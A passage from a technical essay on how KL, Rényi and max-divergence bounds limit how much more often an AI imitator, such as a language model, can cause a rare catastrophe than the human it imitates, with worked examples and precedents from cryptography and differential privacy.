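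However, the protection is not useful for events that are merely close to impossible. With K = 0.01, the bound guarantees that p is at most one in a million only if q is about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ or smaller, which is roughly the chance of guessing 4,349 random digits in a row.

We also cannot establish by observation that q is exactly zero. If the true value were 10⁻¹⁰, a billion recordings of human behaviour would most likely contain no example of A. When the reference is a language model instead of a human, q is usually above zero because the model's standard final step gives every possible next token a positive probability.

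## KL divergence from human to imitator: what ordinary training controls

A bound on the KL divergence from imitator to human restrains p because it averages over what the imitator does. Ordinary training averages over what the human does, so it controls the divergence in the opposite direction:

J = KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

This loses the logarithmic improvement. With J = 0.01, an imitator may take an action about 1% of the time even if the human never takes it.

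The logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning minimises is also called the cross-entropy loss. Its average over the human's behaviour splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Q) + J.

Here H(Q) is the entropy of the human's behaviour, a measure of how unpredictable the human is. Training cannot change H(Q), so an imitator with a lower loss on fresh recordings has a lower J. Developers can estimate the loss because they have recordings of the human and the probabilities the imitator assigns to them. The opposite divergence averages ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the imitator's outcomes, so computing it requires the human's probability for everything the imitator might do, which recordings don't supply.

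Developers don't learn the value of J either. It depends on the human's unknown probabilities, and the loss gives only an upper bound on it, as *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token could be within 0.01 nats of a very unpredictable human, or 1 nat away from a more predictable one.

### The bound on a rare event

Grouping outcomes by whether A happens gives the binary-KL inequality with the roles exchanged:

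q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ J.

If the human never causes A, the first term vanishes and −ln(1 − p) ≤ J remains. Therefore

p ≤ 1 − e^(−J),

which is slightly less than J. An imitator reaches this limit if it copies the human with probability e^(−J) and causes A the rest of the time. The table compares the largest p under a budget of 0.01 in each direction, with total variation alongside.

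| Human's probability q | KL from human to imitator | KL from imitator to human | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.410 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0135 | 0.0082 | 0.0110 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00996 | 0.0016 | 0.0100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00995 | 0.00079 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | 0.00995 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The direction of the KL divergence makes almost no difference for common events. But for rare events, the divergence that training controls gives a bound no better than the one from total variation. In the running example, that bound allows about ten million catastrophes.

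The loss barely changes when the imitator puts probability on these catastrophes, because the recordings contain almost none. Putting 1% of its probability on A adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, which comes from the 1% taken away from everything else. When q is 10⁻⁹, the term for A is slightly negative, about −2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, because p is larger than q.

Over a long task, the bound soon becomes useless. If each step adds 0.01 nats, J reaches 5 nats after 500 steps, and p can then be as high as 99.3% even if the human never causes A. Chen and colleagues prove that J's growth with task length can be unavoidable. In one simple family of language models, for any training method, there is some human for whom J is at least H/(4n) with probability 25% or more, where H is the length of a sequence and n is the number of training sequences. For a thousand-step task in this family, reducing J to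 0.01 therefore takes at least 25,000 demonstrations. If q is 10⁻⁹, keeping p at or below 2 × 10⁻⁹ requires a J of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes more than 800 billion demonstrations.

### Limiting every ratio in this direction

A stricter divergence in the same direction doesn't help. Suppose the max-divergence from human to imitator is at most ε, so that Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds e^ε. Then P(x) is at least e^(−ε)·Q(x) for every outcome, and adding up the outcomes outside A gives

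p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − q).

For q = 0 this is 1 − e^(−ε), exactly the limit that KL gives. The worst-case imitator for KL copies the human 99% of the time, so Q(x)/P(x) is the same for everything the human does. Its largest log ratio therefore equals its average, and limiting the largest adds no further restriction. A bound on the largest log ratio prevents the imitator from giving any action much less probability than the human does, but it sets no separate limit on what else the imitator does.

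Bayesian imitators come with a guarantee of exactly this type. A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of candidate models of the human, gives each a prior weight, and predicts with the weighted sum of their probabilities. If one candidate is exactly right and has weight w, dropping all the other terms from the sum leaves

P(x) ≥ w · Q(x).

The max-divergence from human to imitator is therefore at most ln(1/w) for a course of action of any length. With a million equally weighted candidates, this is 13.8 nats, or an average of less than 0.01 nats per step over the first 1,400 steps. This is a strong result about learning, and it holds whatever the other 999,999 candidates predict. But if the human never causes an event, the corresponding limit on the imitator's probability p of causing it is p ≤ 1 − w, or 0.999999 in this example.

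More data tightens the limit by raising the weight of the correct candidate. At a weight of 99%, p can be at most about 1%. However, recordings cannot lower the relative weight of a wrong candidate that agrees with the human in every recorded situation and differs only in a new one. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that a Bayesian imitator in a novel setting must give meaningful probability to many actions that the human would never take, because its training data doesn't rule them out.

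### Coverage

Recent work on language models has studied what this direction does guarantee. Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as the probability, over outcomes drawn from the human data, that Q(x)/P(x) is at least N. The human's probability is on top, so the profile measures how much of the human's behaviour the imitator produces at no more than 1/N of the human's rate. J is the average of the log ratio and coverage describes its upper tail. The two are related by

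coverage profile at N ≤ J / ln(N/e), for N above e.

Chen and colleagues aim to explain why pre-training makes later training succeed. One way to improve a model's answers is to sample N of them and keep the best, which works only if the model gives good answers often enough for one to appear among the N. Chen and colleagues prove that this property, called coverage, can improve faster than cross-entropy as data grows, without cross-entropy's dependence on sequence length.

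An imitator can have good coverage and still cause catastrophes often. Suppose the human never causes A, and an imitator copies the human half the time and causes A the other half. Then Q(x)/P(x) is 2 for everything the human does, so the coverage profile is zero, its best possible value, for every N above 2.

Another example from the same paper has the opposite implication. If a human very rarely takes some action, a modest set of recordings will probably not include it. A model that matches the observed frequencies then gives that action probability zero, which makes J infinite. If the action is catastrophic, this imitator is safer than the human. J can therefore be infinite when p is zero, even though it can be 0.01 when p is 1%.

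### Closeness to the same model

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning limits the system's divergence from the original model (the reference model), and that model's own training limits the divergence from human to reference model. Together, these two limits may not keep the system close to the human.

Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that the KL divergences from human to reference model and from system to reference model can both be at most ε, for any ε above zero, while the divergence from system to human is infinite. The proof uses biased coins. The human's coin never lands heads, while the reference model's and the system's coins each land heads with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1). The divergence from human to reference model is then −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, and the divergence from system to reference model is zero because the two are identical. The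 divergence from system to human is infinite because the system sometimes gets heads and the human never does. If ε = 0.01 and heads stands for the catastrophe, the system causes it in 0.5% of uses.

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so two distributions within 0.01 of the reference model are within 0.02 of each other. KL divergence does not, although small KL budgets still put an additive limit on how far the system's probability of A can exceed the human's. If both budgets are 0.01 nats and the human never causes A, the reference model's probability of A can be up to 0.995%, and the system's can be up to 2.7%. In the coin example, the system uses none of its own KL budget. Its error comes entirely from the reference model, so a tighter penalty would not remove it.

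### Converting one direction into the other

A cap on the imitator's likelihood ratio would allow a conversion. Write r for P(x)/Q(x). Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, we can add multiples of r − 1 inside each sum without changing its value:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x)(r ln r − r + 1),

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x)(r − 1 − ln r).

No term in either sum is now negative, and the ratio of each term in the upper sum to its counterpart in the lower one increases with r. If r never exceeds c, then

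KL(P‖Q) ≤ J · (c ln c − c + 1)/(c − 1 − ln c).

The factor is about 2.1 for c = 10 and 12.8 for c = 10⁶, so it stays fairly small even when the cap is loose. But once the cap is established, the conversion isn't needed to limit the probability of A, because summing P(x) ≤ c·Q(x) over the outcomes in A gives p ≤ c·q directly. With c = 10⁶, q = 10⁻⁹ and J = 0.01, the direct limit is 0.1%, while converting first gives about 0.9%.

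If the human takes every possible action with probability at least m, the ratio cannot exceed 1/m. This assumption is reasonable for a choice between a few common actions, and m = 5% gives a factor of about 2.6.

Catastrophic events violate the floor by definition. If q is 10⁻⁹, no outcome in A can have a higher probability, so m is at most 10⁻⁹ and the factor is at least about 20. Even with m equal to 10⁻⁹, a J of 0.01 becomes 0.2 nats in the other direction, which allows a p of up to about 1.3%, compared with 1% under the original bound. If q is zero, there is no floor at all. Long tasks also violate the floor, even without catastrophes, because at most 1/m outcomes can each have a probability of m or more, and the number of possible courses of action is usually far larger.

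Language models do satisfy a floor, but on the wrong distribution. The positive probability they give every token limits Q(x)/P(x) but leaves P(x)/Q(x) unrestricted.

### Where language models misplace probability

The bounds allow an imitator to place probability on things the human never does, and measurements show that language models do so. Human probabilities are unknown, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a neural network as the "human". They trained it on ordinary text, generated a million sentences from it, and trained new models on those sentences. They could then compare the new models' probabilities with the true ones, which were those of the original network.

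The new models gave too little probability to sentences from the artificial language. They had to do so on average, because the mean of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes drawn from Q is −J, which is never positive. The more informative findings are that the error was larger for rarer sentences and that the missing probability had not gone to common ones. When LeBrun and colleagues garbled sentences with up to 30 random edits, the model gave the garbled sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off.

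Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, measured an event for which q is exactly zero. The same word can often be split into tokens in several ways. The tokenizer always chooses the same split for a given text, so the alternatives never occur in the training data, however large it is, but models still generate them. Vieira and colleagues prove that removing the probability a model gives to these alternatives lowers J by exactly −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that a generated text contains one of them. The bound from earlier in the section therefore holds with equality here.

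For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the correction lowers the loss on newspaper text from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per text. This drop of 1.4 bits corresponds to a p of about 62%. Across the six models in the study, p ranges from roughly 45% to 75%. These are estimates from 2,000 samples per model, and the test for impossible splits occasionally makes mistakes. Impossible splits are harmless, since the text reads the same either way, but they show how little the training objective penalises something that never happens in the data. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they occur in more than half of all generated texts but account for less than 1% of the loss. The probability of an impossible split at any one token is usually tiny, but it accumulates over the text.

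False statements are a more consequential case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted to error-free training data will generally still produce errors. The clearest example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, a model straight from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof requires a form of calibration, and the paper shows that minimising cross-entropy tends to produce it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined the relation empirically and found that the exact coefficients vary considerably with the model and the data, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

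This result doesn't carry over directly to catastrophes. Kalai and colleagues point out that models avoid many other errors, such as spelling mistakes, because there is a pattern to learn. "People don't delete hospital records" may be such a pattern. They also stress that the result concerns models that have only been pre-trained, and that a system can avoid false answers by declining to answer.

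Scaling up may remove the excess probability only slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared each model's loss on human text with the entropy of its own output. The two would be equal if the model matched the human perfectly. In models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the entropy was much higher than the loss, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. For prose, the gap shrank so slowly with model size that reducing it tenfold would take around ten billion times as much data. For computer code, it shrank faster. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces something it has seen only once or twice, and then has to continue from unfamiliar text. High entropy means that the output is too varied, but it doesn't measure how much of the extra variety is harmful.

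The usual remedy is truncation, which forbids the least probable tokens at each step. Cao and colleagues note that it improves text quality but raises the loss. The human sometimes uses the forbidden tokens, so a strict cut-off can make J infinite even while it reduces the probability of text the human would never write.

### Training on the reverse divergence

If the other direction gives better protection, we could train on it instead. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) argues for this. It shows that behaviour cloning minimises the divergence from human to imitator, and points out that this objective has no explicit penalty for doing things the human wouldn't do.

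Their example is a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. Suppose the imitator can only choose one direction, with a fixed amount of random variation around it. Minimising the divergence from human to imitator makes it aim between the two routes, because it must give reasonable probability to both, and it often hits the tree. Minimising the divergence from imitator to human makes it pick one side. It then leaves out half of what the driver does, but almost everything it does is something the driver might have done.

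Ke and colleagues tested this in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre, which the demonstrator avoids by going left or right. They computed the exact divergences for every available policy. The policy that minimised KL divergence from imitator to human went around the centre, while the policies that minimised KL divergence from human to imitator and Jensen–Shannon divergence went through it. This difference depends on the imitator being unable to represent both routes, because an imitator that could match the demonstrator perfectly would reduce all three divergences to zero.

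Outside such small examples, the developer can't compute the objective directly, because it contains ln Q(x) for outcomes the imitator produces and the developer has only samples from Q. Ke and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Their estimate is a lower bound on the divergence between how often the two take each action in each state, which is itself a lower bound on the divergence between whole courses of action. A small estimate therefore doesn't prove that the divergence is small, as a safety guarantee would require.

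Another approach is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. This provides human data where it is most needed, and can correct common mistakes such as steering into trees. But each answer is a sample, not a probability. Distinguishing a q of 10⁻⁹ from a q of 10⁻⁶ in a single situation would take on the order of a million answers, and confirming that q is no higher than 10⁻⁹ would take billions.

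## Rényi divergence: a power-law guarantee

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so even a huge ratio adds little to it. Rényi divergences average a power of the ratio, so making a rare event far more likely increases them much more. For a fixed bound on the divergence, the largest possible p therefore falls as a power of q.

For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence from imitator to human is

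D_α = ln[Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^α] / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence takes the logarithm after averaging, so the logarithm doesn't shrink the individual ratios. In the running example, the worst-case imitator for a KL budget of 0.01 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 6.4 nats, because A alone adds p²/q, or about 630, to the sum inside the logarithm.

### Deriving the bound

The power law follows from Hölder's inequality, which states that for any non-negative functions f and g,

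Σ f(x)g(x) ≤ [Σ f(x)^α]^(1/α) · [Σ g(x)^(α/(α−1))]^((α−1)/α).

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, gives the proof. Let g(x) = Q(x)^((α−1)/α) and f(x) = P(x)/g(x), and sum over the outcomes in A only. The left-hand side is then p. The second factor on the right is q^((α−1)/α), because raising g(x) to the power α/(α−1) gives back Q(x). In the first factor, f(x)^α equals Q(x)·(P(x)/Q(x))^α, which is one term of the sum in the definition of D_α. The terms in A add up to at most the whole sum, e^((α−1)D_α). Therefore

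p ≤ (e^(D_α) · q)^((α−1)/α).

As with KL, a finite divergence guarantees p = 0 if the human never causes A. For positive q, the exponent is ½ at order 2 and approaches 1 as the order rises.

Mironov points out a weakness of this bound. As the divergence shrinks to zero, the limit on p should shrink to q, but it stops at q^((α−1)/α). The reason is that the proof ignores everything outside A. Keeping those outcomes gives the two-outcome inequality for Rényi divergence:

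p^α · q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α · (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D_α).

Dropping the second term on the left gives the Hölder bound again. But when p and q are small, that term, which comes from harmless behaviour, is close to 1, and with a small budget the right-hand side is only slightly above 1. The first term, which comes from A, can therefore be at most the small difference between them, whereas the Hölder bound lets it be as large as the whole right-hand side. Atar and Merhav note that the Hölder bound is exact only for an imitator that always causes A and otherwise behaves as the human does when causing it.

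The table gives both limits for the running example, with q = 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 0.01 nats at the stated order.

| Order α | Exponent of q | Hölder limit on p | Exact limit on p | Expected catastrophes in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,200 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 74 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 |

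The last column uses the exact limits. A KL budget of the same size allows about 790,000 catastrophes, so even a Rényi budget of order 2 lowers the limit by a factor of 250.

Imitating a more careful human also lowers the limit much more than it does under KL. If q falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the limit falls by a factor of about 1,000 at order 2 and about 250,000 at order 10, compared with a factor of three under KL.

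### Order 2 and the chi-squared divergence

At order 2, we can solve the exact inequality for p by hand. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) = e^(D₂) − 1,

so a budget of 0.01 nats at order 2 corresponds to a χ² of 0.01005. Chi-squared has the general form given at the start, with f(r) = (r − 1)², so grouping outcomes cannot increase it. With two outcomes, the sum becomes (p − q)²/q + (p − q)²/(1 − q), which simplifies to (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Since this is at most χ²,

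p ≤ q + √(χ² · q(1 − q)).

The term √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 when the human causes A and 0 otherwise. So p can exceed q by at most a fixed number of standard deviations, and a rarer event has a smaller standard deviation. In the running example, the upper bound on p is 10⁻⁹ + 3.17 × 10⁻⁶.

A bound of order 2 is still far from a multiplicative guarantee. It permits p/q to be about 3,200 when q is 10⁻⁹ and about 100,000 when q is 10⁻¹². Guaranteeing that the imitator causes A at most twice as often as the human when q is 10⁻⁹ would require χ² to be about 10⁻⁹. That is only slightly looser than the KL bound of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ that gives the same guarantee.

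### Choosing the order

Higher orders give a much tighter bound. By the Hölder bound, p/q is at most e^(D_α) · q^(−1/α). For q = 10⁻⁹, the factor q^(−1/α) is 31,623 at order 2, 8 at order 10 and 2 at order 30. The exact inequality gives a similar result for the same q, where a divergence of at most 0.01 nats at order 29 keeps p below 2q. To keep the same guarantee for rarer events, the order must grow in proportion to ln(1/q). Order 40 gives roughly the same bound on p/q for q = 10⁻¹² as order 30 gives for q = 10⁻⁹.

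However, a given imitator's divergence also rises with the order. Mironov describes the resulting trade-off, in which raising the order strengthens the exponent but may make the divergence very large. If we know the divergence at every order, we can compute the limit at each one and keep the smallest.

Dupuis and colleagues analyse this optimisation. They write Q for the distribution in question and P for the reference, the reverse of the letters used here, and they define Rényi divergence with a factor of 1/(α(α − 1)) instead of 1/(α − 1). Their divergence must therefore be multiplied by α to give D_α. In the present notation, their bound says that for every α above 1,

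ln p ≤ ((α − 1)/α) · (D_α − ln(1/q)).

This is the logarithm of the Hölder bound. Their theorem identifies the best α by means of a family of distributions T_α, where T_α(x) is proportional to P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α). At α = 0 this is the human's distribution and at α = 1 it is the imitator's. Above 1 it exaggerates the ways in which the imitator differs from the human. The best order is the one at which

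KL(T_α‖Q) = ln(1/q),

and the limit on p is then e^(−KL(T_α‖P)). A rarer event has a larger ln(1/q), so it calls for a higher order. If the likelihood ratio has a finite maximum, the best order for a sufficiently rare event can be infinite.

KL(T_α‖Q) increases with α, and at α = 1 it equals KL(P‖Q), the KL divergence from imitator to human. An order above 1 can therefore satisfy the equation only if KL(P‖Q) is below ln(1/q). Otherwise, no order gives a bound better than p ≤ 1, and a KL bound doesn't restrict p either. The theorem assumes that the imitator and the human can produce the same outcomes, and that the divergence is finite for at least some orders above 1.

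### A worked example

Suppose an action is a single number, such as the size of a steering correction, and a human driver's corrections follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The imitator's corrections follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a small bias, so their mean is 0.141. A correction above 6 is catastrophic. The human makes one with probability q = 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the imitator with probability p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 2.4 times as high.

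For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance μ apart, Mironov derives the Rényi divergence D_α = αμ²/2. This is α times the KL divergence, which is μ²/2, or 0.0099 nats here. The table shows how much of the imitator's safety we can establish with each measure.

| Measure | Value | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| KL from imitator to human | 0.0099 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
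| Rényi, order 2 | 0.020 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.099 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rényi, order 45 | 0.45 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rényi, order 200 | 2.0 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rényi, order 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Max-divergence | infinite | 1 |

The Rényi rows use the Hölder bound. The limit is lowest near order 45, where it is about 4% above the true probability. The KL limit is more than 300,000 times too high because it must also hold for an imitator that puts all its divergence into A. That imitator has about the same KL divergence as this one, but its Rényi divergence at order 45 is 13.4 nats rather than 0.45.

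The max-divergence is infinite because the likelihood ratio, e^(0.141x − 0.0099), has no upper limit. This barely matters for the event in question because the ratio is 2.3 at a correction of 6 and reaches 10 only at about 16.4, a correction the human would exceed about once in 10⁶⁰ occasions.

The theorem's condition is easy to interpret here. T_α is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean αμ, and its KL divergence to the human is (αμ)²/2. Setting this equal to ln(1/q) puts the mean at 6.44, just beyond the threshold for a catastrophe, and dividing by 0.141 gives an order of about 46. (The limit is nearly flat around its minimum, so orders 45 and 46 give almost the same result.)

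The same calculation works for any imitator whose divergence is at most kα at every order, for some constant k below ln(1/q). The best order is √(ln(1/q)/k), and the limit becomes

p ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/q) − √k)²).

Atar and Merhav derive a formula of the same shape, with a plus sign, for how much less likely a slight change in a distribution can make an event. (Their result concerns the rate at which probabilities shrink over a long series of independent draws.)

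With k = 0.0099, this formula allows p to be 2.5 times q when q is 10⁻⁹ and about 20 times q when q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The permitted ratio grows so slowly as the event becomes rarer that the guarantee is nearly as good as a cap on the likelihood ratio for any event likely to matter in practice.

This depends on the divergence being finite at high orders, and a different kind of small error can make it infinite. Suppose that the imitator has no bias but that its corrections have a standard deviation of 1.1, 10% more than the human's. Its KL divergence from the human is 0.0097 nats, almost the same as before. But its Rényi divergence is infinite at every order from about 5.8 upwards, according to a formula that Atar and colleagues give for normal distributions with different spreads.

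The best available order is now about 5.6, which limits p to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. This bound is still close to the true value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The imitator is 25 times as likely as the human to make a correction above 6, and about 6,400 times as likely to make one above 10. In this example, p falls roughly as q to the power 0.83, so a power law is the best guarantee any method could prove.

### Long tasks

Rényi divergence also accumulates over a course of action. Mironov proves that if the divergence at order α is at most ε at each step, whatever happened earlier, then the total over n steps is at most nε. A thousand steps at 0.01 nats each could therefore add up to 10 nats. For q = 10⁻⁹, that total allows p to reach 0.5% at order 2 and 0.006% at order 10, compared with 52% under KL.

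A stricter limit on each step gives a much better result. Suppose that at every step the imitator's probability of each action is within a factor of e^0.01, or about 1%, of the human's in both directions. Multiplying these factors over a thousand steps allows the imitator to be e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the human to cause A. But this would require every step to push in the same direction by the full amount. Mironov shows that, if each step's log ratio is at most ε in size, the divergence at order α is at most 2αε² per step. After choosing a suitable order for the whole task, this gives

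p ≤ q · exp(2ε√(n ln(1/q))),

which is about 18 times q in this example.

Mironov credits Bun and Steinke's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) with reducing the constant from 2 to ½. The total divergence is then at most 0.05α nats at every order α, as it would be for a small bias in a normal distribution. Setting k = 0.05 in the formula from the worked example reduces the limit to about 7 times q.

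### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers had already needed to bound the probability of rare events when sampling from an imperfect copy of a distribution. Lattice-based schemes, which rest on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, often draw random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. The security proof assumes that the numbers follow this distribution exactly, but a real device stores the probabilities to a limited number of bits. The exact scheme corresponds to the human, the device to the imitator, and a forged signature to the catastrophe. Cryptographers must therefore show that rounding the probabilities does not make a very unlikely forgery much more likely.

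*Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2017) explains why total variation, which cryptographers call statistical distance, is needlessly strict here. The distance must be smaller than the probability of the least likely successful attack the proof must cover. A Rényi bound remains useful even when e^(D_α) is much larger than 1, because the divergence multiplies the attacker's chance of success instead of adding to it.

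They calculated the precision needed by BLISS-IV, a signature scheme with a security target of 192 bits, which means that an attacker's computing time divided by the chance of success should be at least 2¹⁹². They allowed rounding to reduce security by at most one bit.

| Analysis | Binary digits per stored probability | Size of the table in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 192 | 4,032 |
| KL divergence | 97 | 2,037 |
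| Rényi divergence of infinite order | 57 to 79 | 1,197 to 1,659 |

The ranges in the last row cover attackers who see between 2⁴² and 2⁶⁴ signatures. In this analysis, the required precision depends on the number of random samples the device draws, not on how rare a successful attack is.

The KL analysis uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives little protection against rare events. It therefore bounds the probability of success when the attack is repeated against enough independent keys to make success likely.

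Bai and colleagues also consider finite orders. Order 2 needs less precision than infinite order, but its guarantee is weaker. If an attack succeeds with probability p on the device, the guarantee is only that it succeeds with probability at least about p² on the exact scheme. This is the order-2 bound, with its square root, rearranged. They report that later work avoided almost all of this loss through its choice of order, but needed slightly more precision.

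The advantage does not extend automatically to every security proof. For encryption, an attacker often tries to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, and the measure of success is the difference between two probabilities that may both be near ½. A bound on how much each probability can be multiplied does little to constrain a small difference between them. Bai and colleagues needed an additional technique for these problems, which works only when anyone who receives one sample can use it to generate fresh samples of both kinds.

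### The precedent in privacy

Differential privacy compares the output of a statistical analysis with the output it would have produced if one person's record had been missing. The standard version caps the likelihood ratio between the two. Adding normally distributed noise is a common way to protect data, but it makes this ratio unbounded, as in the steering example. Mironov therefore proposed a definition that bounds the Rényi divergence at a chosen order.

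One way to interpret the definition is to imagine a person who worries that contributing their record will lead to a bad outcome, such as an insurer refusing to cover them. The Hölder bound limits how much contributing can raise the probability of that outcome. Mironov gives figures for a divergence of 0.1 nats at order 10. A probability of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586 (a factor of 1.17), 0.001 to 0.00218 (a factor of 2.2), and 10⁻⁶ to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ (a factor of 4.4). At 10⁻⁹ the factor would be 8.7.

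Mironov acknowledges that this makes the guarantee harder to apply than a cap on the ratio, because the permitted factor depends on the original risk. This is a serious problem for imitators, because nobody can measure a very small q directly. If developers overestimate q, for example by assuming 10⁻⁹ when it is 10⁻¹², their limit on p is still valid but higher than necessary, whereas if they underestimate q, the limit is too low.

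Another common definition of privacy permits a small additive term:

p ≤ e^ε · q + δ.

A Rényi bound implies a guarantee of this form for any δ between 0 and 1, with ε = D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) uses tighter conversions that other researchers published in 2020, but with any fixed δ, the resulting probability bound still cannot fall below δ. In the running example, the divergence is 0.01 nats at order 10, and the Hölder bound limits the expected number of catastrophes to 8. Converting the Rényi bound first with δ = 10⁻⁶ raises the limit to about 1,000.

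Using the Rényi bound directly requires the divergence at more than one order, but not at many. Mironov compared the bounds from the best possible order with those from the best of 13 fixed orders (12 from 1.5 to 64, plus infinity). The bounds were nearly identical for a mixture of three standard privacy methods repeated up to 100 times, with event probabilities down to 10⁻⁶.

### Establishing a bound at high order

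Cryptographers and privacy researchers can calculate these divergences because they know both distributions. Developers of an imitator usually have only recordings of the human. The orders that give the strongest guarantees for rare events are the hardest to estimate from recordings.

In the steering example, the sum that defines the divergence at order 45 comes mostly from corrections near 45 × 0.141, or about 6.3. A million recordings of the human would typically contain nothing above about 4.8, and corrections below that supply only about 6% of the sum. An estimate from these recordings would therefore tend to be too low, even if the developers knew the exact likelihood ratio for every recorded correction. In this example, we can calculate the missing part from the formula for the normal distribution. For a learned imitator, a bound at high order has to come from the way the system is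 built or from assumptions about behaviour that nobody has observed.

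## Max-divergence: a multiplicative guarantee

At any finite order, the ratio p/q that a Rényi bound permits keeps growing as the event becomes rarer. At infinite order it stays fixed. The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio,

D_∞(P‖Q) = ln max P(x)/Q(x),

where the maximum runs over everything the imitator might do. If it is at most ε, then P(x) ≤ e^ε·Q(x) for every outcome. Adding up the outcomes in A gives

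p ≤ e^ε · q.

In the running example, ε = 0.01 allows at most 1.01 expected catastrophes in a billion uses, compared with one for the human. If the human becomes ten thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the limit on p also falls by a factor of ten thousand. Under a KL bound of the same size, it would fall by less than half. Even a loose cap can therefore be useful. If an imitator is never more than a thousand times as likely as the human to do anything, it could cause an average of up to a thousand catastrophes in a billion uses at q = 10⁻⁹, but at most 0.1 at q = 10⁻¹³.

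### The converse

Only a max-divergence bound can give this guarantee for every event. If p ≤ c·q holds for every event, it holds for each single outcome x, so P(x) ≤ c·Q(x) and the likelihood ratio never exceeds c.

When outcomes form a continuum, as steering corrections do, each one has probability zero, so the argument has to use a set of outcomes instead. We take the set of all outcomes whose likelihood ratio is above some value larger than c. If the imitator had any chance of landing in that set, the set would violate the inequality. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that, in general, the max-divergence equals the logarithm of the largest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all events A. A multiplicative guarantee that covers all events must therefore cap the likelihood ratio.

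The guarantee has to cover all events because developers can't list every catastrophe in advance. If they could specify a set of outcomes that included every catastrophe, it would be enough to cap the likelihood ratio within that set. For a single known event, it would be enough to cap the ratio of the event's total probabilities under the two distributions. The biased steering system in the previous section has an unbounded likelihood ratio, yet it is only 2.4 times as likely as the human driver to make a correction above 6.

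### Harm of any size

The same argument works for expected harm. Let h(x) be the harm that outcome x causes, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying P(x) ≤ e^ε·Q(x) by h(x) and summing over all outcomes gives

expected harm of imitator ≤ e^ε · expected harm of human.

Unlike the inequality for total variation, this one does not depend on an upper limit on the harm. The next table uses the earlier example of the clerk who occasionally makes a very expensive mistake. In both columns the human's expected cost from the mistake is $1 per file, but in the second column the mistake is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more expensive. Each bound has a budget of 0.01.

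| Bound | $1 billion, once in 10⁹ files | $1 trillion, once in 10¹² files |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | $1.01 | $1.01 |
| Rényi, order 2 | $3,200 | $100,000 |
| KL from imitator to human | $790,000 | $520 million |
| Total variation | $10 million | $10 billion |

Only the first row stays the same as the stakes rise.

A cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee usefulness, because it restricts only how much more often the imitator does something than the human does. In the first section's example, the human clerk answers half of all files. An imitator that answers none and doubles the probability of everything else stays within a cap of 2.

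### Why a cap is hard to establish

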